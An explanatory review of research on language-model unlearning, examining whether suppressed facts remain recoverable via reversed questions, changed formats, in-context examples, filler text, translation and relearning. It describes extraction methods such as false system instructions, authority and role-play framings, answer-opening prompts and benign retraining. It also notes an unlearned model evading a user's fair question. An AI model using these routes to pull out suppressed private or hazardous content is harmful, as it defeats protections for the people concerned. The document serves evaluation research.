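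Models trained to recall a fact in both directions still seem to store each direction as a separate entry. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that hide words and make the model predict them from the words on both sides. Both methods improved reversed answers, but accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The model's activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. With one of the methods, a linear classifier given the change in activations from one fact to another couldn't tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. However, a linear test could miss a more complicated connection.

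In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured recall failures in much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without written or hidden reasoning, they did not reliably recall 26% to 34% of the facts when asked four questions about each fact, two direct and two reversed.

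Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Private details and trade secrets, which are common targets for avoidance training, are likely to be rare too.

When models designed for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. Models can also use reasoning to deduce an answer, but these were single facts that needed no chain of deductions, so recall is the more likely explanation.

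In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which shows that changing the task can make a stored fact usable. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and merely fail to recall one of them, but this doesn't follow, because a list of options lets a model use the forward link. For example, a model asked which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club can check where each listed band first played.

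They found that rephrasing a question had no significant effect on accuracy across 104 statistical comparisons, which seems to conflict with Jang, Kim and Lee's findings. This is most likely because facts from Wikipedia appear across the web in many wordings, while Jang, Kim and Lee's models were trained on only one wording of each new fact. The comparisons also used the overall distribution of scores, so they could miss cases where a new wording helped with some facts and hurt with others. For well-known facts in large models, a simple rewording probably matters much less than a reversed question or a change of task.

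Many of the remaining failures occur at the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while random or wrong first tokens lowered accuracy. However, the correct token also reveals part of the answer. If it is the 47 in Oskeld's four-digit code, a model that has never seen the code has a 1% chance of guessing the rest, up from 0.01% for the whole code. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, so they evidently held some information about answers they had failed to start.

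### How the rest of the prompt can displace knowledge

A prompt can also make a model less likely to use what it knows by offering another way to answer. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 sixty problems from five sciences. For example, the model might have to use temperature readings to estimate how fast an object is cooling, then apply Newton's law of cooling to predict when it will reach 30°C. Each prompt contained either no solved examples or ten examples listing inputs and answers produced by the same law.

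The examples led GPT-5.2 to fit patterns to the numbers, and the share of its solutions that derived the answer from a recalled formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in every science. Its accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. In geoscience it rose from 55.3% to 68.7%, largely because the examples corrected mistakes in how the model applied the formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience. Naming the right formula alongside the examples didn't restore GPT-5.2's accuracy in economics, which was 67.9%.

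In three smaller open models, the researchers measured the probabilities directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the examples lowered the log-probability of the answer given by the scientific law by an average of 1.70 nats. A drop that size makes an answer less than a fifth as likely, even though the model's weights had not changed. An unlearning test that puts solved examples before each question could therefore show an apparent loss of knowledge that is caused by the examples.

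Vocabulary had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the scientific terms with pseudonyms, GPT-5.2's accuracy without examples fell from 55–88%, depending on the science, to 2.5–14%. Ten examples raised it to 22–40%. Jang, Park and colleagues conclude that the model recalls formulas by recognising domain words rather than by analysing the problem's mathematics.

The fall overstates how much recall failed, because the pseudonyms removed information needed to choose Newton's law of cooling as well as cues for recalling it. If a problem no longer mentions temperature or cooling, a person who knows the law may not be able to tell that it applies, since a few numbers can fit many formulas. Either way, a model that can't answer a disguised question after avoidance training may have been unable to answer it before.

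When a prompt contains a false statement, the wording of the question can determine whether the model uses its own knowledge. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that first stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The largest shift was in Qwen3-14B, between a standard question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

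In Pythia-2.8B, inserting an irrelevant 128-token passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, similar filler instead made the memorised answer more likely. Filler can change what a model recalls even without avoidance training, so testers who use it also need to try it on the original model.

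### Several routes to one fact

How much a failure to answer reveals depends on how often a model that holds the content would fail on the same prompt. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the content is gone, and f the probability that a model still holding it gives no correct answer. If a model without the content never guesses it, then after one failure

P(gone | failure) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

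Suppose p, the probability that Oskeld's code is gone, starts at 50%, and f, the share of such prompts that a model holding the code would fail, is 30%. One failure then raises the probability that the code is gone to 77%. If avoidance training on the direct question succeeded, a model that still holds the code will almost always fail that question, so f is close to 1 and a failure leaves the probability at about 50%. The same is true of a reversed question that the model could never answer. Ten failures on similar prompts are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because the same missing link may explain them all.

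A useful test prompt is one that the avoidance training did not cover and that the original model could answer. Testing therefore requires comparing the unlearned model with the original, as well as with a reference model never trained on the content. Without the comparison to the original, a tester can mistake an ordinary recall failure for successful unlearning.

The same results suggest why a penalty on one prompt may not suppress a fact in others. If the model retrieves the fact through largely separate weights for two prompts, K in the earlier formula for one training step is small, and a penalty on one prompt has little effect on the other. Penalising 4719 after "What is Marta Oskeld's locker code?" may do little to stop the model from answering "Whose locker code is 4719?" or completing the newsletter.

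The experiments suggest two ways this could happen. The context-state results are consistent with a single stored fact that only some prompts can reach. A penalty could then stop the direct question from reaching the fact while leaving it available to other prompts, although damage to the fact itself would affect them all. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results are consistent with separate entries for the two directions. In that case, even a penalty that erased the entry the direct question uses could leave the reverse entry intact, so removing the code would require erasing both.

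## Suppression trained in one question format and tested in others

Researchers can test whether avoidance training suppresses a fact only in the trained format by changing the format of the task. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) did this in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, using facts about 200 well-known people. They give the example of a model that no longer answers a direct question about when Stephen King was born, but still fills in the year in an incomplete sentence or picks it from a list. They call this dependence on the format of the training examples form-dependent bias.

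### Two hundred people and four formats

Ye and colleagues used four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question answered with a letter, and a question answered one character at a time. The fill-in-the-blank sentences covered the same facts as the multiple-choice questions, and the direct questions covered the same facts as the character-by-character ones. Comparing formats within either pair therefore shows the effect of format alone.

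The experiments tested four methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Refusal training and DPO used questions and answers to teach the model to say that it didn't know. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about the person. The table shows how far each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B, as a share of its original value. The figures in brackets are for facts in the retain set.

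| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |

Ye and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In one, cross-task transfer failure, the effect of training weakens as the task becomes less like the training examples. This is clearest for refusal training and DPO, which have a large effect on direct questions and almost none on multiple-choice questions.

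Results on the retain set suggest that these two methods suppressed more than facts about particular people. Refusal training lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 58% for the targeted facts and by 48% for the others, so most of the drop was not specific to the targeted facts. Ye and colleagues also saw models refuse questions about unrelated subjects. This resembles the format rule in the earlier two-feature example, where the model avoids a kind of question whatever its topic. Consistent with this explanation, refusal training and DPO clearly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answers, but had little effect on two multiple-choice tests. A habit of refusing may carry over from one fact to another, as Jang and colleagues found that practice with a form of request does.

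The second type, unseen-token generalisation failure, occurs when the answer consists of tokens that the training never penalised. Gradient ascent on text about King makes the token 1947 less likely, but it doesn't directly affect the letter A, which might be the label for 1947 in a list of options. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right answer by 49% in fill-in-the-blank questions and by 20% in multiple-choice questions about the same facts.

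Part of that gap comes from the scale, since guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 57.2%, which is 31% of the way down to chance. That is still a much smaller effect than on the fill-in-the-blank questions. Refusal training lowered accuracy 9% of the way to chance.

Multiple-choice questions also display the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Spelled-out answers give no such help, so they better test whether the choice of tokens matters. The Llama-3-8B results support the explanation that it does, since gradient ascent lowered scores on direct answers by 42% and on spelled-out answers by 15%. In Mistral-7B, gradient ascent lowered scores on spelled-out answers by 55% and NPO lowered them by 80%, more than either method lowered scores on direct answers. But scores on spelled-out answers about retained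 facts also fell, by 42% and 72% respectively, so the training seems mainly to have damaged Mistral's ability to spell out answers at all. Neither method lowered Mistral's multiple-choice score by more than 4%.

The researchers' own method edits the weights so that the model identifies the target as someone else. Even this method lowered Llama-3-8B's direct answers by 71% but its multiple-choice answers by only 25%.

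### Two ways to score a multiple-choice question

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D or of the answers written out in full. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that this choice can affect whether a tester concludes that an unlearned model still has the knowledge or has lost most of it. Brief further training restored the model's original accuracy when the score used letters, but restored less of it when the score used the text of the answers.

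Multiple-choice scores may also fail to distinguish a model that has lost its knowledge of a subject from one that can no longer write about it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions. Methods that were equally good at stopping Llama-3-8B from choosing the correct option differed sharply when it had to answer in its own words. In one example, its open answers were malformed and meaningless.

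### The opening of the answer

Changing the format can also mean starting the answer for the model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then looked at questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. The answers begin with template wording such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in", followed by the birth details and the name.

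They measured how strongly training had suppressed each part with a ratio:

R = (average loss on template tokens) / (average loss on name tokens)

R is the average loss on the template tokens divided by the average loss on the name tokens. If these losses were 6 and 2, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.25% and 14% per token, R would be 3. R rose steadily during unlearning, so the training was suppressing the template more than the name.

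To check that this mattered, Yoon and colleagues gave the model the question together with the opening of the answer, up to the word before the name. The recovery rate was 0.9 with this prompt and lower with the question alone, which eventually produced no names at all in their main experiments. The test covered ten authors, so each name changes the rate by about 0.1 and the figure is rough. But guessing can't explain it, because the researchers counted only exact matches. A birthplace in Kuwait might suggest the surname Al-Kuwaiti, but not the full name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

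This result is odd because the penalty covered the whole answer, including the name after the same opening. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to repetition. The questions and answers follow the same few patterns, so the penalties on those patterns add up, while each name gets only its own penalties. Another possible reason is that a gradient ascent step lowers a token's logit by η(1 − p), as described earlier, so it lowers the logits of likely tokens less. After fine-tuning, a name token might have a probability p of 0.99 given the template, while a template word with plausible alternatives might have 0.6. The step would then lower the name token's logit by 0.01η and the template word's by 0.4η.

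Retraining gave similar evidence. The researchers took a model that no longer gave the names and trained it on one of two harmless sets. One had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other had full-name questions about different authors. In one comparison, training on the full-name questions brought back 80% of the suppressed names after 23 steps, although that set contained none of them. Training on the other questions about the same authors, which did contain the names, brought back none after up to 47 steps.

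Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. The reversal curse may explain part of the difference, because the first set teaches the model to go from a name to a birthplace, while the test asks it to go from birth details to a name. This doesn't affect the result for the second set. Training on other people's names could not have taught the model the tested names, so they must still have been in its weights.

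When the researchers varied the wording of the questions during unlearning, the model's use of the template and the name declined together. The recovery rate was 0.3 at step 25 and zero later, both with and without the opening.

### How the model first learned the facts

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the wording earlier, while the models were learning the facts. They taught Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B 862 facts about 100 invented people, using one phrasing for some facts and three for others. They then trained the models to forget 100 of the facts and tested them with phrasings that had not appeared in either stage.

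Their score measures how selective the unlearning is. As unlearning gets stronger, let u be the share of the model's original knowledge of the targeted facts that remains, and r(u) the share of its knowledge of the other facts. The score is the area under the curve:

S = ∫₀¹ r(u) du

S is 1 if the other facts are unaffected and 0.5 if the model loses them at the same rate as the target facts. If the curve has the form r = uᵏ, a score of 0.63 means that halving the model's knowledge of the targets also removes about a third of its knowledge of the other facts. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent with one phrasing per fact in the forget set.

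| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One phrasing for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three for the targets, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| One for the targets, three for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs that mix several facts | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Teaching the target facts in three phrasings made them harder to unlearn, as we would expect if each phrasing helped create another way to retrieve a fact. But it also tripled the number of training examples of each fact, so some of the effect may come from repetition.

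Wu and colleagues also conclude that unlearning works better when the model has learned each fact in several phrasings. They suggest that varied wording gives the model's knowledge a more orderly internal structure, which makes it easier to target. The gain was clear in Gemma2-2B, where it reached 0.06, but in Llama2-7B it was between 0 and 0.03 across the four versions of unlearning they tried.

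The order of the facts in a text made a larger difference. When the models had learned from paragraphs that mixed facts together, gradient ascent removed the targeted facts no faster than everything else. If Oskeld's code appeared only in a newsletter paragraph that also gave her job, training a model to avoid the code might make it forget her job too, even if the forget set never mentioned the job. Putting each fact in its own sentence restored most of the selectivity. Targeting everything about a person at once also helped, with scores of 0.56 for Llama2-7B and 0.55 for Gemma2-2B.

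These results make it risky to compare unlearning methods across benchmarks without knowing how the models learned the facts. A celebrity's birthplace appears online in many wordings, often among other details, while each fact in TOFU has its own question and answer.

### Narratives: a case where suppression carried over

Avoidance carried over much better in Makovska and Fletcher (2026), *Between Suppression and Collapse*, which deals with political narratives instead of facts. One narrative is that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the other is that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. Makovska and Fletcher asked four multilingual models directly for these narratives, collected the answers that endorsed them, and trained the models to make those answers less likely. They used gradient ascent, two variants of it with a retain term,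 and NPO, and supplied no replacement answers.

They tested the results at four levels of indirectness:

- A direct prompt asks why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade.
- An attributed prompt says that some commentators make this claim and asks for their reasoning.
- A contrastive prompt asks for a comparison with explanations that emphasise Russia's own decision.
- An abstract prompt replaces the names with letters: alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C.

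The forget set contained only answers to direct prompts. The next table shows how much the number of endorsing answers fell at the first three levels, and the share of all answers after training that were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

| Level | NATO: fall | NATO: unusable | Taiwan: fall | Taiwan: unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74% | 13.6% | 77% | 3.5% |
| Attributed | 66% | 12.4% | 68% | 1.5% |
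| Contrastive | 70% | 8.1% | 58% | 2.0% |

An endorsing answer that turned into gibberish counts towards the fall. If every unusable answer to the direct NATO prompts had previously endorsed the narrative, broken text would account for 28% of the fall there. Makovska and Fletcher allow for this in a combined score:

SCE = s(1 − g)²

where s is the fall in endorsing answers and g is the share of unusable ones. If endorsing answers fall from 40 to 10 out of 50 and five answers are unusable, s is 0.75, g is 0.1 and the score is 0.61.

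The researchers saved a version of each model every ten training steps. Early versions had barely changed and late ones often produced broken text, so the researchers chose the version that scored best on 15 responses, five from each of the first three levels. They therefore selected versions partly for how well suppression had carried over, and the final results include the same 15 responses. A developer who tested only direct prompts before deciding when to stop training would probably get less transfer than the table shows.

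The damage went beyond unusable answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. One version of TAIDE, a model based on Gemma, earned the maximum score of 1.0 on the Taiwan narrative in English, but its perplexity on retained answers rose from about 1.9 to 220. Its accuracy on a small multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Gemma-12B scored 0.98 on the same narrative, and its perplexity rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7. Suppression can therefore carry over without severely damaging the model, but it didn't do so reliably. In Traditional Chinese, Qwen-14B endorsed the Taiwan narrative in 64 of 150 answers before training and in 88 to 103 afterwards, depending on the method.

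An automatic classifier produced these counts, and it made many errors. When the researchers checked it against their own labels for direct prompts, 74% of the answers it marked as endorsing the narrative met their strict definition. It also classified each response without the prompt, so at the attributed level it could label a faithful summary of what some commentators believe as an endorsement. Some of the trained models stopped giving such summaries. When asked to summarise the argument that the United States uses Taiwan for its own interests, TAIDE instead described the island's semiconductor industry and American support for it. This left the user's fair question unanswered, though a developer might count it as successful suppression.

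The abstract prompts instead tested whether a model would supply the real names itself and attach the narrative to them. Before training, the models never did this for NATO, Russia and Ukraine in 27,720 answers. Afterwards, they did it 43 times. For the United States and Taiwan, the number rose from 40 to 68. These rates are tiny, but they show that the trained models could still link the abstract narrative to the real countries.

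Comparison with passwords and birth years is limited because the direct, attributed and contrastive prompts all contain the narrative, so the model doesn't have to recall it. Training can succeed by changing the position the model takes, and that change may well carry over between ways of raising an argument. Every prompt also asked for the same form of answer, one or two sentences of prose, whereas Ye and colleagues found the weakest transfer when the model had to answer with a letter.

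### Strength of training and general damage

Stronger training might make avoidance carry over to other question formats, but it might also just make the model worse at everything. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report figures in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* that help distinguish these possibilities. They took claims from scientific papers and wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions about each one. An assertion–reason question gives two statements and asks whether the second explains the first. They split the questions into two sets covering the same claims, trained on one set and tested on both.

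The table shows accuracy before and after training in four of their runs, all of which used a retain term. The last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model, claims and method | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, computer science, gradient ascent | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, computer science, gradient ascent | 78% → 38% | 94% → 89% | 65% → 61% |
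| OLMo-3-7B, retracted papers, gradient ascent | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine, NPO | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |

Strong suppression on the trained questions did not guarantee suppression on others. Llama-3-8B lost 40 points on the computer science questions it was trained on and only 5 on the others. Suppression transferred very well in the medical run, but the model also lost 44% of its margin over guessing on MMLU. Accuracy on both retain sets rose during that run, so a developer who checked only those sets would have thought the model was unharmed.

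With the same NPO method, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of questions about retracted papers fell from 76% to 1.8%. If that set included a proportionate share of true-or-false questions, guessing would have scored far higher. In that case, the model must have been avoiding the correct answers or no longer answering in the expected form. Neither would be evidence that it had lost the claims.

OLMo's run on retracted papers is harder to explain by general damage, because accuracy on the other questions fell by 33 points and MMLU by only 3. Accuracy also fell by 19 points on questions about papers that the retracted ones cited, so more than half of the 33-point drop may have been a wider loss of knowledge in the same fields, but the rest looks like real transfer. Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays largely within the trained set, which is true of most of their runs but not this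 one. They also found stronger forgetting for true-or-false and assertion–reason questions, for claims with more paraphrased questions, and for claims less deeply rooted in the pretraining data.

### Training on text instead of questions

The choice of loss seems to matter less than the text it is applied to. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, NPO's results in Llama-3-8B were close to those of gradient ascent, while DPO's were closer to those of refusal training, even though NPO and DPO are closely related. NPO and gradient ascent used ordinary text with no replacement answer, whereas DPO and refusal training used questions and a refusal. Because the methods differed in both the kind of text and the presence of a replacement answer, the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

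Training on text can also lower scores on questions in a quite different format. For example, RMU lowered scores on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. This is an exception to the unseen-token failure, perhaps because RMU disrupts activations instead of penalising particular answer tokens.

Yoon and colleagues found similar transfer with gradient ascent. They trained Zephyr-7B to avoid biomedical articles, and its answers to questions about a passage on two enzymes became much worse. They then retrained it on sentences that copied the structure of the original passage but replaced the key terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "stalactites". After about 24 steps, the model answered almost as well as it had before unlearning. Retraining on nonsense questions that copied the structure of the test questions helped much less. The test used only a short passage, but it shows that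 avoidance can carry over from text to questions while the content remains in the weights.

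## Rewording, framing and translation, and how to read a recovery rate

A user can also keep the task the same but reword the question, give a reason for asking it or translate it. Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tried all three on models trained to forget two of TOFU's invented authors. In English, their prompts recovered 72.8% to 84.3% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for an "unprotected" model. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post about the study, presents these results as a gap between standard tests and tests with strategic prompts. The models clearly kept some of the facts, but the evidence that strategic framing helped recover them is weak.

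### Eight kinds of prompt

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 authors, then applied NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU to separate copies. The forget set had 40 questions. For each question and each kind of prompt, a second language model wrote a prompt and revised the prompt if it failed. A third model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer they revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

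Role-play prompts give the model a character. Authority prompts give a respectable reason for asking, and false system instructions imitate a message from the developer. The other prompts state the question directly, set it in a hypothetical world, give the model options, request structured reasoning, or start a text for the model to complete.

| Kind of prompt | RMU | AltPO | SimNPO | NPO | Average of the four |
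|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False system instruction | 87.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Authority | 87.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Hypothetical | 82.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Role-play | 87.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Direct | 82.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Completion | 95.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Structured reasoning | 82.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
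| Multiple choice | 70.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| All eight kinds | 84.3% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 72.8% | 76.8% |

The direct prompts add little to the original question, yet they recovered 80% of the answers on average. Authority prompts and false system instructions together averaged 86.6%, which is fewer than three more questions out of 40. With so few questions, all about the same two people, that difference could easily be chance. The labels are also imprecise, since one revised prompt labelled multiple choice listed no options and asked for a summary of possible answers.

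Gupta and colleagues don't report how the models' answers to TOFU's original questions would score under the same method. Their claim that the models seemed to have forgotten the authors under ordinary questioning is based on forget quality, a different kind of measure.

### What forget quality can miss with 40 questions

The statistical test behind forget quality is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions. Let Fᵤ(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most x, and Fᵣ(x) the same share for the never-trained reference model. The test uses

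D = max over x of |Fᵤ(x) − Fᵣ(x)|

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. With 40 questions, it depends on D as follows.

| Largest gap | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| 5 questions in 40 | 0.92 |
| 6 in 40 | 0.77 |
| 12 in 40 | 0.054 |
| 13 in 40 | 0.029 |

NPO and AltPO each had a forget quality of 0.919, which corresponds to a gap of five questions. RMU's 0.765 corresponds to a gap of six, and SimNPO's 0.999 to a gap of about three.

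With only 40 questions, the test has little power. Suppose an unlearned model has exactly the same truth ratios as the reference model on 28 questions but strongly favours the right answer on the other 12. The gap can't exceed 12 in 40, so the difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level, even though the model has kept 30% of the facts. With 400 questions, a gap of about ten percentage points would be significant.

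Low power probably doesn't explain the high recovery rates, though. When Gupta and colleagues made the models forget 20 authors (400 questions), forget quality for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO was still between 0.94 and 0.99. A likelier reason is that forget quality is based on the probabilities of prepared answers, while the recovery rate is based on what the model writes. Forget quality also compares the two distributions as a whole. If training makes the right answer too unlikely on some questions and leaves it too likely on others, the differences can partly cancel out.

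### Which answers count as recovered

One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model said that Al-Kuwaiti's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the answer scored 0.739 and counted as correct. In another, a correct answer scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. The researchers picked the ten answers to cover a range of methods and scores, so the three disagreements don't give an error rate for the whole experiment.

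Six of the ten answers revealed at least part of the fact, but what the models wrote is more informative than the count. Four of the six would be very hard to guess. For example, the AltPO model correctly stated that Basil Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and the NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence about how the parents of the other author, Nikolai Abilov, had influenced his writing. Those facts must still have been in the weights. The remaining two answers are weaker evidence. One said that Al-Kuwaiti is male, and the other made general remarks about LGBTQ+ themes in reply to a question that already mentioned the author's LGBTQ+ identity.

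None of the four hard-to-guess answers came from the RMU model, although it had the highest recovery rate, 84.3%. Two of its three audited answers wrongly described Abilov as a writer on computer programming, and one of these counted as a recovery with a score of 0.213. Fluent wrong answers may therefore account for part of RMU's recovery rate.

Across all 1,280 answers, the automatic scores correlated strongly (0.924) with word overlap with the reference answer. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but a model that hasn't seen the facts in TOFU can still reach a word overlap of about a third, so a threshold of 0.2 could let through answers that mostly repeat the question.

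Retries make guessing more likely to succeed. If a never-trained model passes on a single attempt with probability q, its chance of passing at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.2 and five attempts, this chance is 67%.

### The missing baseline

Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a never-trained model, even in the appendix, although calculating forget quality requires such a model. They also don't define the "unprotected base model" that scored 87.5%. It is probably the model fine-tuned on all 200 authors, before unlearning. If it were Llama before any training on TOFU, 87.5% would itself be the never-trained rate, and the other rates would not be evidence that the models had kept anything.

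Assuming the first reading, let R be the recovery rate after unlearning, B the rate before it and G the rate for a never-trained model. The share of the model's original advantage over guessing that survives is

S = (R − G) / (B − G)

The table shows S for several invented values of G.

| Never-trained rate G | NPO (R = 72.8%) | RMU (R = 84.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 96% |
| 40% | 69% | 93% |
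| 60% | 47% | 88% |
| 70% | 16% | 82% |

The same 72.8% could therefore mean that NPO left most of the facts accessible or that it suppressed most of them. Scores for different unlearning methods on the same questions and prompts were only weakly correlated, from −0.02 to 0.29. This counts against guessing as the main explanation, because an easily guessed answer should score well whatever the method. But random error in the scores would also weaken the correlations.

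### Translated questions

Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10% for every method, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

This doesn't show that avoidance carries over to other languages. The translated questions had no strategic framing, and the researchers scored the answers by word overlap, with a threshold of 0.3, instead of with the judge model. They don't describe translating the answers into English. If the reference answers were in English, a correct answer in Hindi would share almost no words with them, while one in German might share names and titles. The German rate was four questions in 40 for all four methods, which suggests that the wording of particular questions or answers mattered more than the unlearning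 method.

The original model may not have been able to answer the translated questions either. It had learned the facts from English text, and recall can fail after changes much smaller than translation. Without the original model's score on these questions, we can't tell whether the 2.95% reflects successful suppression, a recall failure that was there from the start, or correct answers that the scoring missed.

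### Rewording with a known chance level

Multiple-choice questions give a clearer baseline. In the study where filler text brought back the ELM model's knowledge of biology, Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms or replaced those terms with variables, and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before the questions.

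Of the fillers tried on ELM, only the Hindi text worked, restoring about three quarters of the accuracy the model had lost. The other seven methods showed no comparable recovery. RMU and two of the others also kept most of the models' general knowledge. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, and three more resisted rewording but scored lower on general knowledge, so some of their resistance may come from wider damage to the models.

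RMU's low score needs care as well. Only 40% of its answers began with one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were right. The researchers gave every other answer the chance score of 25%, so the overall figure is

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

The model's readable answers were well above chance, so the 31% alone does not show that it was guessing throughout. It may have given a letter mainly when the question was easy. When Jang and colleagues instead took the most probable letter as the answer, the results were similar overall, so they doubt that badly formatted answers concealed much of the models' knowledge.

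RMU therefore looks robust to rewording on WMDP but has the highest recovery rate in Gupta and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, and WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, while Gupta and colleagues tested invented biographies taught by fine-tuning. But the scoring may matter just as much. A wrong multiple-choice answer scores zero on WMDP, whereas a wrong description of Abilov's books could count as a recovery. The WMDP result also holds only for the prompts tried, since relearning tests have recovered much of the same knowledge from RMU models.

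### Framings that add information

When a framing raises the recovery rate, its extra words may be giving the model useful information. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They asked each question plainly, with an emotional appeal, with a logical argument and in the voice of someone with authority. For unlearning, they used WHP, which trains the model on generic replacement text, and gradient ascent with a KL retain term.

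Authority framing produced more correct answers than the plain question in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was in Llama-2-13B after WHP, where correct answers about senators rose from 30.3% to 48.7%. But the authority prompts also tended to name more people, places and events, or ones more central to the subject. The researchers measured this with a score:

E = Σ f(n) × 0.85^h(n)

The sum runs over the names in the prompt. Here f(n) is how often name n appears, and h(n) is its distance from the nearest prominent character or senator in a network of names that occur together. A prompt with one prominent character and one name two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. When a statistical model held this score fixed, authority framing slightly lowered the chance of a correct answer overall, so the added names may have helped more than the appearance of authority.

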